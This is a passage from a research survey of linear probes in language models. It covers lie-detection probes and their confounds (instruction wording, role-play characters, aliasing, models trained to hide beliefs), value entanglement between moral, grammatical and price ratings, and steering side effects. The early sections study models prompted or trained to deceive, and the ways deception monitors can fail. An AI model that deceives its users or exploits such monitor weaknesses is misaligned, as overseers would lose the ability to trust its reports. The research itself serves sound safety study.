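How well the instruction stands in for lying depends on how often the model obeys it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie and the model writes its own answers:

agreement between the labels = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

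In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive, so the label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied agreed on 78.5% of examples. If a model always obeys, the two labels agree on every example, and it is impossible to tell from those examples whether the probe detects lying or the instruction.

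Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, but the results would look much the same if the probes detected the role that the instructions set up.

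One of their examples supports this second reading. The model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard instruction-pair probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may count the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. On a dataset that included several such roles, the probe's AUROC was 0.374. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

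### A stress test with characters who get facts wrong

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026) tested published probes on role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They wrote prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions that the characters would get wrong. Three models answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 replies.

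They count the in-character replies as lies because the replies contradict what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. This is debatable because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, and then the reply wouldn't be a lie. The test is informative either way, because it shows whether a probe's score depends on the facts or on the character's beliefs.

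If each reply stays with its own prompt, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also put both replies after the *character's* prompt, so that a flat-earther says in one copy that the Earth is flat and in the other that it is round. They then built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against another cue:

- **Probable text:** The model plays a quiz that rewards wrong answers. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is more probable than the right one.
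- **Character's belief:** The prompt says that Nora privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Obedience:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the format, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The probes were all linear but had very different training data. Two were trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words, including negated versions. Zou and colleagues and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues each built a probe from instruction pairs, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built one from scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest. Cundy and Gleave used truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation. Cooney and colleagues ask the model "Did you lie?" after its reply, and their probe reads the activation at its answer. Two minimal probes compare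 "yes" and "no" as answers to one question.

These are the AUROCs for ranking correct replies above incorrect ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Own prompts | Character's prompt | Probable text | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
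| Instruction pairs, Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instruction pairs, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Two replies to one conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
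| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most probes did well with the original prompts, but two fell below 0.5 when both replies followed the character's prompt. The true reply coming from a different conversation doesn't fully explain the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both replies after the assistant's prompt instead.

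The plain-text truth probe reads from a poor position, the last token of the statement. Moving it to the marker that ends the model's turn raised its score with the original prompts from 0.628 to 0.900.

Obedience caused the most trouble. Every earlier probe but one ranked the false answers above the true ones, and the exception had ranked most replies backwards with the original prompts. Even the probes trained on truth labels failed, possibly because their training data contained no conflict between truth and instructions. When a user asks for a fact in a chat, a true answer also follows the user's instructions.

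However, the obedience test can't show that a probe ignores truth. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 when the answer is correct and by 2 when the format is correct. Then "(13)", the true answer in the wrong format, scores 1, and "[11]", a false answer in the correct format, scores 2, so the false answer always scores higher. If we swap the weights, the true answer always scores higher, although the probe still responds to the format. The AUROC only shows which cue has more weight. Adding "[13]" and "(11)" would make this a crossed design, in which each cue can be scored separately.

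The new probe was trained on the same kind of true and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model is instructed to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest. In these examples the honest answer disobeys the instruction and is less probable, so the perfect scores on the obedience and probability tests are unsurprising. The scores on the characters are better evidence, but the probe was weaker on fictional worlds. In Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693 on the wizard when both replies followed his prompt.

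The three small tests also don't cover every cue. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but 0.171 with the character's prompt. This may be because the model answers the follow-up question in character, since a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round would believe he had lied.

### Identical words and unprompted lies

A lie detector can also respond to the wording of a reply. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which models deny knowing answers they know. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

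To remove this cue, they kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They tested three directions built by subtracting the average activation in honest roles from the average in deceptive ones. These scored 0.712 to 0.721, below 0.733, the upper end of the range covering the middle 95% of random directions. On Mistral, one such direction beat the random ones, at 0.784 against 0.755.

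A direction meant to detect knowledge did better, scoring 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama. Al Zami and colleagues built it from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. The lies and the honest denials were still replies to different questions, so some of the score could come from the subject matter.

Prompts are harder to rule out as a cue, because most tests prompt the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies.

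This drop is what we would expect if the detectors had been responding partly to the prompts, but it could also come from a shift in the scores relative to the threshold. A threshold error had already inflated one well-known result. An instruction-pair probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how the code set the threshold, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%.

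### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu studies the extreme case, in which the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same throughout the training data. He calls this "perfect aliasing". In his experiments, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value:

| Who asks | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
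| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether the task is to detect the true answer or the prescribed answer, so no training method can use those labels to identify the concept we meant. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements have the same problem.

With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Whenever the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly by the true answer, it ranks that pair incorrectly by the prescribed one. The two AUROCs must therefore add up to 1:

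AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true answer

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it gave every rival a false answer. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, but the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The truth was still readable, because a new probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 for the true answer. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

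Aliasing doesn't always reverse the score. An ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.815 on a Llama model that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit. The training labels are compatible with either a reversed or an unreversed score, and which one occurs depends on the model's activations.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Training a new probe for each condition can also mislead researchers. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions about deceiving rivals, worded in 14 different ways. A single truth probe, trained under another wording and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials for all 14. New probes trained on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, and the low scores could be mistaken for evidence that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth.

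For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes.

Freezing isn't always the better choice. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities, such as 74 items in one queue and 21 in another. Probes trained on bits stated in the prompt and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both kinds, along with several other checks:

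- Train on honest and deceptive contexts together when labelled examples of both exist.
- Vary which letter stands for which answer, so that a probe can't succeed by reading the next letter.
- Report how often the model lies separately for each true answer. A model that always tells rivals "0" lies about half the time without using the truth at all.
- When comparing models, read tokens that play the same part in each model's chat format, and report the uncertainty of every score.

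The main weakness of the experiments is that the prompt usually states the secret bit, so a probe with perfect accuracy may only be detecting the bit copied from the prompt. The queue version partly addresses this. In Gemma, probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, but when the model had to work out the bit, their accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers.

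### What a character would believe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) tested whether a truth probe responds to what a character would say. The researchers collected two kinds of false statement on similar topics for 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. The first kind were claims that people of the character's era believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and the second were claims that they would have rejected.

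A linear probe separated the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth probe's, which is no larger than we would expect from two random directions. But probes with a plain cosine near zero can still rank examples alike, so the truth probe's scores are better evidence. It scored both kinds of falsehood well below statements that were true and accepted at the time, which averaged 0.41. The believed falsehoods averaged −1.10 and the rejected ones −0.97.

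The accuracy of 95.2% may overstate how well the model represents an era's beliefs. Claude wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, and a probe could use differences in style. A classifier trained only on the wording would show how much these differences contribute.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. This moved the scores of the believed falsehoods 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones, and the models defended such claims only 14% of the time when challenged. Training that made the model broadly misaligned moved the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities 28% of the way, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time.

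These results seem to conflict with the stress test, where several probes failed under role-play. The difference may arise because the role-play study placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model had no reply of its own that could obey or break an instruction. A truth probe may be fairly stable in that setting and still respond to obedience when applied to the model's answers.

The researchers warn that their truth probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief. The near-zero cosine doesn't settle this, because it concerns only what the character would endorse. They add that the probes were trained on straightforward facts and may capture something different in plausible-sounding falsehoods. Comparing believed and rejected falsehoods to which the model assigns equal probability would help separate likelihood from the other explanations.

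## Moral, grammatical and economic value

We use the word "good" for a brave act, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch, but we rarely confuse the three. Cho and colleagues tested whether language models confuse them. They suspected so, partly because the same word covers all three and partly because chat training rewards preferred answers without specifying what makes them better. They call the confusion "value entanglement", and their experiment shows how a crossed design works. They presented a first version in 2025, which covered only morality and grammar.

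### Seventeen actions in four versions

The experiment starts from 17 actions, of which seven are morally good, three neutral and seven bad. To cross morality with grammar, Cho and colleagues wrote each action with no errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more. This gives 68 sentences. One group of native English speakers rated them for morality and another for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to 10:

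| Sentence | Errors | Grammar rating | Morality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 0 | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | 4 or more | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I took the elevator instead of climbing the stairs. | 0 | 9.57 | 1.10 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 0 | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperately patients since many weeks quietly. | 4 or more | −7.45 | −9.20 |

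People's two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 across all 68 sentences, so the sentences separated the two qualities as intended. The ratings also revealed a mistake in the materials. "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" was meant to contain one error, but it is correct English, and people rated its grammar 8.56.

A second set of 68 sentences crosses the same actions with the price of an irrelevant object. In the kidney sentence, for example, the speaker notices the nurse's watch, which is a Casio ($25), a Seiko ($450), an Omega ($7,500) or a Patek Philippe (about $39,500). Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the correct answers and collected no human ratings for this set, so we don't know whether people would also rate a clock as less valuable when it hangs beside someone selling fake medicine.

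### Ratings that follow morality

Cho and colleagues then asked models to rate the sentences for one kind of value at a time. Qwen 2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that does contain an error, about spending one's "retirement saving" on clean water for villages. People rated the grammar of the two sentences 8.22 and 4.95, respectively.

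The influence ran almost entirely from morality to the other judgments. These are the correlations for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Qwen's ratings of | With morality | With grammar | With price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Grammar | 0.45 | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Price | 0.73 | Not tested | 0.30 |

The comparisons with morality and grammar use human ratings, with one exception. The 0.73 figure uses Qwen's moral ratings because no people rated those sentences. The price column uses the logarithm of the retail price.

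Qwen's price ratings were poor when the objects appeared in sentences, but when it rated the same objects without the surrounding sentences, the correlation with price was 0.78. A lack of information about prices therefore doesn't explain the poor ratings.

The question about price may have confused the models, though. It asked them to rate the value of "the purchasable good involved in the scenario" without naming the object. In the sentence about counterfeit medicine, that could mean the medicine instead of the clock on display nearby. Cho and colleagues therefore tried other prompts on the models that had shown a significant effect, which were 11 models for grammar and 19 for price:

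| Change to the prompt | Grammar: models still affected | Price: models still affected |
|---|---|---|
| Define the kind of value | 6 of 11 | 5 of 19 |
| Give examples of ratings | 10 of 11 | 16 of 19 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 0 of 11 | 4 of 19 |

When models were given the definition of economic value, which included an instruction to ignore moral and emotional connotations, the correlation between moral and price ratings in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, fell from 0.89 to 0.01. Most of these models can evidently separate price from morality when the task is clear. Qwen 2.5 7B is an exception. After step-by-step reasoning, its correlation for price was still 0.68, although its correlation for grammar fell from 0.48 to 0.16. (The 0.48 is from a later table and differs slightly from the 0.46 above.) Example ratings strengthened the grammar effect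 in ten of the 11 models.

Sentence improbability doesn't explain the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings. It was a possible explanation, as it was for truth probes, because bad acts and bad grammar can both make a sentence improbable as text. Cho and colleagues measured how improbable each sentence was under Qwen. Improbable sentences got clearly lower grammar ratings (a correlation of −0.59), but their moral ratings were hardly lower (−0.15). When they controlled for improbability, moral and grammatical ratings still had a correlation of 0.49.

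The small number of actions is a more serious limit. The significance tests treat all 68 sentences as independent, but a model that responds unusually to one action will probably do so in all four versions of it. A few unusual actions are unlikely to explain the large correlations, but small ones, such as the 0.24 between moral and price ratings in Mistral Small 24B, are much less certain than their significance levels suggest.

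### Placing one sentence on two directions

To look for entanglement in the activations, Cho and colleagues built a direction for each kind of value from 48 contrasting pairs, none of which appear in the test sentences. They took the activation at the last token and used the difference of means. The pairs looked like this:

- **Morality:** smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, against detonating a nuclear device to cause a tsunami.
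- **Grammar:** "I go to the store everyday", against "I goes to the store everyday".
- **Price:** a Fabergé egg, against a plastic Easter egg.

They checked the directions on separate material. For morality, they compared the positions of 464 other scenarios along the direction with people's ratings of them. For grammar, they compared corrected and uncorrected sentences, and for price, they used the values of 98 other objects. They also tested the directions on animal sizes, US state temperatures and the wetness of different kinds of weather, none of which the directions should track.

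Each test sentence then gets two scores, its positions along the moral and grammar directions. Because the design is crossed, these scores should be uncorrelated if each direction responds only to its own kind of value. Across 27 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. This maximum probably overstates the typical overlap.

This correlation isn't quite a transfer score, because it would also rise if both directions responded to something else, such as sentence length. Positions along the *grammar* direction act as the scores of a difference-of-means grammar probe, so the effect of morality on them is closer to a transfer score. At layer 21, these positions depended on the number of grammatical errors, as expected, but depended more on whether the action was good or bad. The number of errors had no significant effect on positions along the moral direction.

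Correlated labels in the training pairs can't easily explain this result, since a sentence about going to the store describes an equally innocent act with or without a grammatical error. The test sentences could more easily explain it, because the good and bad actions differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in morality, and 17 actions are too few to average these differences out.

Morality separates the sentences at layer 21 much more strongly than grammar does. As in the earlier example of truth and sentiment, this would make the two effects unequal even if the overlap were the same, so the asymmetry doesn't necessarily mean that morality has a special role.

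The results for Gemma 2 9B are hard to interpret because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, the grammar direction at layer 20 responds strongly to errors, but in the other its response is not significant. If the second table is right, the direction failed to detect grammar, so its response to morality is weak evidence about whether the model entangles the two concepts.

The evidence from activations is weakest for price. In Qwen 2.5 7B, positions along the moral and price directions had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. Cho and colleagues found a similar reversal in the other two models they examined closely, and they interpret the reversals as an inversion in the middle layers. But the model gave higher ratings to objects in good stories, and the strongest correlation in the activations is negative, so it can't directly explain those ratings.

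The price direction may not work well on these sentences. At layer 9, morality had a large effect on the sentences' positions along it, while price had no significant effect. In the newer Qwen3 8B and 14B, neither morality nor price had a significant effect at the layers chosen for the analysis, even though the moral and price ratings in those models were correlated at 0.67 and 0.76. Cho and colleagues built the direction from bare names of objects and then applied it to the last token of a full sentence, where the object may no longer matter much.

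The researchers did rule out the possibility that the price direction was responding to famous brands. When they replaced phrases such as "Banksy painting" with "famous painting" and rebuilt the direction, its peak correlation with the moral direction rose to 0.78 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.95 in Gemma 2 9B. The overlap therefore doesn't depend on brand names, but this result doesn't show that the new direction tracks price in the test sentences.

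### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues next changed the activations to see whether moral information was interfering with the other ratings. They changed one layer at a time, at every token, using

new activation = h − α(h · d)d

where h is the activation and d the moral direction, scaled to a length of 1. With α = 1, this removes the part of the activation along d. With α = 2, which they call double ablation, it reverses that part, so a position of 3 becomes −3.

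Cho and colleagues first confirmed that ablation damaged moral judgment. In Qwen's middle layers, it lowered the correlation between the model's ratings of the 464 other scenarios and people's ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. The same ablation improved the grammar ratings. It also raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, still below the 0.78 for objects on their own. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers counted a change only if it was also larger than the change in an unrelated task, rating the sizes of animals.

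Simple removal helped the grammar ratings too, but only double ablation worked reliably enough to serve as the main method. This is surprising if the direction contains all the interference, because reversing the interference should be as harmful as leaving it alone. Suppose a grammar rating is the sum of a grammar signal and 0.8 times a moral signal, where the two signals are independent and vary equally. The correlation between the rating and grammar is then 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78. The effect of each intervention depends on how much of the moral signal lies along d:

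| Moral signal along d | No change | Removed (α = 1) | Reversed (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Half of it | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the reversed half cancels the half that the direction didn't capture. The advantage of double ablation therefore suggests that the direction captured only part of the moral influence, or that later layers restored some of it. Double ablation also doesn't remove moral information, since a probe could still read the reversed values.

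Reversing the *grammar* direction also improved the moral ratings at some layers, although grammar had hardly affected those ratings. A better correlation after a reversal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reversal removed interference. Reversing random directions of comparable strength would show how often such improvements happen by chance.

Reversing the price direction had no consistent effect on price ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, because those ratings were already poor. The direction's failure to represent price well in these sentences could also explain the result.

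### Moral value or pleasantness

Good acts are usually pleasant to read about and bad acts unpleasant, so the models might be reacting to pleasantness, or valence, instead of morality. The two can't be separated in the original sentences. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate each sentence for both, the ratings had a correlation of 1.00.

Their first control uses 17 morally neutral scenes, from sinking into a hot bath after a cold day to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. They crossed these scenes with the same four levels of error and, separately, with objects at the same four price levels. If pleasantness causes the entanglement, it should distort the ratings about as much as morality did.

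| Model | Grammar: pleasantness | Grammar: morality | Price: pleasantness | Price: morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Pleasantness affected grammar ratings less than morality did in all 11 models, and its effect was significant only in Gemma 3 4B. Its effect on price ratings was significant in eight of 19 models and averaged 0.32 across all 19, compared with 0.54 for morality. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model that Cho and colleagues studied in most detail, was one of the three in which pleasantness affected price ratings more than morality did.

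Pleasantness could still influence the grammar ratings despite a smaller effect. A dead rat is much less unpleasant than an attack on a crowd, one of the original actions. If the effect grows with the strength of the feeling, milder scenes would produce weaker correlations even if pleasantness were the whole cause.

The second control keeps the moral content but reverses the mood. In one story, a stallholder has a terrible morning but runs after a customer who has overpaid. In another, the stallholder sells out by noon and keeps the extra money. Claude rated both stories 5.0 for pleasantness, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8.

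Across the whole set, this lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar sentences and 0.67 in the price sentences. Qwen's moral and grammatical ratings still had a correlation of 0.38, or 0.30 with pleasantness held constant. Its moral and price ratings had a correlation of 0.45, or 0.46 with pleasantness held constant.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the entanglement comes from moral value specifically. For grammar ratings, the evidence favors this conclusion. For price ratings in Qwen 2.5 7B, the two controls together suggest that morality and pleasantness each have an effect. Morality and pleasantness also remain correlated, which makes the statistical adjustment less reliable, because any error in Claude's pleasantness ratings leaves some of the effect of pleasantness in the results. A fully crossed set, like the one proposed earlier for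 truth and sentiment, would avoid this problem.

Both controls also test only the ratings. Cho and colleagues don't report where the hot bath and the dead rat fall along the moral direction, so that direction could still track pleasantness. If it does, that could be why reversing it improved the price ratings. One could test this by building a direction from the neutral scenes alone, reversing it, and seeing whether the price ratings improve as much. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* leaves a similar question open. It found a common component in several moral directions but did not use a matched control to compare that component with general emotional salience.

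Independent evidence suggests that moral directions are largely general. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models using pairs of short phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

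For each pair, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced one attention head's output with its output from the run on the better phrase. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. They then measured how much the model's verdict changed. The ten heads they had chosen in each model for their effect on moral verdicts accounted for about the same share of the effect on other kinds of judgment as on moral ones. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

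These heads also responded to good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct was in question. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, their share was the same for luck as for prudence or manners. Directions built from moral pairs had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with directions built from the other kinds of judgment. Adding the direction from the non-moral judgments also made the models' moral verdicts more favourable.

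Much of Cho and colleagues' moral direction is therefore probably a general signal for good and bad. However, Liga and colleagues mostly measured the probability of words such as "right" and "wrong", so the direction they found may partly reflect the model's tendency to answer with a positive word, as with the value axis that Lu and colleagues found. Their pairs also varied only one standard at a time, so they show that different judgments use the same components, but not that one judgment distorts another.

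The models in their study still distinguished the standards. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the correct standard for 81% to 92% of the phrases. So a model can represent which kind of value is involved and still use one mechanism to evaluate all of them.

### Models without the effect

Many models showed little or no entanglement in their ratings:

| Model | Weights | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with grammar | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with price |
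|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | 0.07 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Closed | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Among closed models, grammar ratings clearly followed morality only in the old GPT-3.5, but price ratings did so in the small GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The open models GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 rated both grammar and price almost independently of morality. In Qwen3 32B, only the price ratings followed morality.

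Chat training isn't the only cause of the effect where it occurs. Base models are poor at giving ratings, so Cho and colleagues compared positions along the directions instead. They found significant correlations between the moral direction and the other two in base models too. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the base and chat versions were statistically indistinguishable at the layers where ablation had helped. In Mistral Small 24B, the correlation between moral and grammatical positions at one layer differed by 1.07 between the two versions, so it must have been positive in one and negative in the other, since no correlation can exceed 1.

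The internal activations of closed models aren't available, so Cho and colleagues used embedding models, which convert a text into a single list of numbers. They built directions from contrasting phrases, such as "ethical" against "unethical" and "well written" against "poorly written". In OpenAI's embedding model, the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.58, while a control direction for physical movement correlated at 0.04 with each. The positions of the 68 sentences along the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.80. Cho and colleagues infer from this that closed models may confuse the kinds of value internally even when their ratings don't show it.

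The grammar directions barely detect grammar, so they can't show whether a model confuses grammar with morality. Positions along the grammar direction had a correlation of 0.68 with people's moral ratings but only 0.14 with their grammar ratings, and in Google's embedding model the correlation with grammar ratings was −0.09. Phrases such as "well written" also express approval, which builds some overlap into the directions. Finally, an embedding model represents how similar texts are, and grammatical errors may hardly matter for that task, so it could discard information that GPT-5.4 clearly uses when it rates grammar.

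## Transfer tables covering many concepts

Most of the experiments so far compared two or three concepts. With more concepts, researchers can arrange the scores in a table that has a row for each probe and a column for each test concept. Here is an invented example with AUROCs:

| Probe trained on | Truth | Sentiment | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Sentiment | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
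| Tense | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The diagonal holds each probe's score on its own concept, which should be high. All other cells are transfer scores. Each row shows which other concepts a probe responds to, and each column shows which probes respond to a concept. Tense is a useful reference because it has little to do with truth or sentiment. Its transfer scores near 0.5 suggest that this procedure doesn't produce scores as high as the truth probe's 0.70 on sentiment for every pair of concepts.

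Any reading of a large table has to allow for chance. With 20 concepts there are 380 cells off the diagonal, and about 19 of them would fall outside the usual 95% range around 0.5 even if no probe responded to any other concept.

### Sentences with independent labels

Mueller and colleagues built their December 2025 table from sentences randomly generated from a set of grammar rules. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a topic (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The labels vary independently, so the set works much like a crossed design.

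The researchers trained a separate probe for each label value, such as "past" or "positive", on the middle layer of two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The probes were almost perfect on their own values and at chance on the values of other concepts. They scored below chance on other values of their own concept, as they should. For example, suppose we test a perfect "positive" probe on detecting negative sentences, where half the test sentences are negative and the rest are evenly split between positive and neutral. The probe rejects every negative sentence and accepts every positive one, so it classifies only the neutral ones correctly, which gives 25% accuracy.

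This is a good example of probes passing the cross-concept test, but the conditions were favourable. The sentences are short and formulaic, and words such as "brilliant" and "malevolent" reveal much of the sentiment, so a classifier given only the wording would probably do well too. The table shows that probes can separate these concepts when the labels are independent, but natural text could be harder.

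Mueller and colleagues also made the labels correlate by including more positive sentences among those about science. They measured how closely each probe's output tracked its own concept on test sentences with independent labels. The results changed little up to a label correlation of about 0.5 and dropped sharply at 0.9. They found a similar pattern when they correlated past tense with passive voice.

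A correlation of 0.5 could still affect transfer. In the earlier example with a label correlation of 0.3, the regression probe reached 0.64 on sentiment, although its AUROC on truth in a crossed test set would have fallen only from 0.92 to 0.91.

### Separate to read, hard to change separately

Mueller and colleagues' steering experiment produced a much less tidy table. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. For each label value, they found the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how the steering changed every label.

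Steering usually raised the intended label but often changed several others too. The researchers divided the intended effect by the total effect on the values of other concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the label correlation. Each total covers seven to nine values, so a typical side effect was about half the size of the intended effect at a ratio of 0.25 and about 15% of its size at 0.84.

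In one example, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" without steering by describing a parent buying a box of pencils. When the researchers steered it towards science, it wrote about a girl born with a rare genetic disorder. The topic changed as intended, but the story also became sadder.

Steering one concept can also change another, even when probes can tell the two apart. A probe's weights can be trained to cancel out the other concept, but steering adds a vector to the activation, and every part of that vector affects the rest of the model.

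For example, suppose that changing a sentence from present to past tense moves its activation by (2, 0), and changing it from negative to positive moves it by (1, 2). A tense probe with weights (2, −1) is unaffected by sentiment, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A sentiment probe with weights (0, 1) is unaffected by tense, so both transfer scores would be 0.5. But if we steer by adding the tense probe's weights to the activation, the sentiment score falls by 1, which is half the normal gap between positive and negative sentences. Adding (2, 0), the difference between past and present, would leave the sentiment score unchanged.

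Even that cleaner vector could cause side effects in later layers. If steering towards fantasy makes the model predict curses and dragons, the final layer may represent a more negative text, even though the topic and sentiment directions did not overlap at the steered layer. That would reflect how topics and moods occur together in the training text. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a paper on medical errors by language models, points to another cause. A model can store more features than its activations have dimensions, so some features must share directions, and steering along one also changes others.

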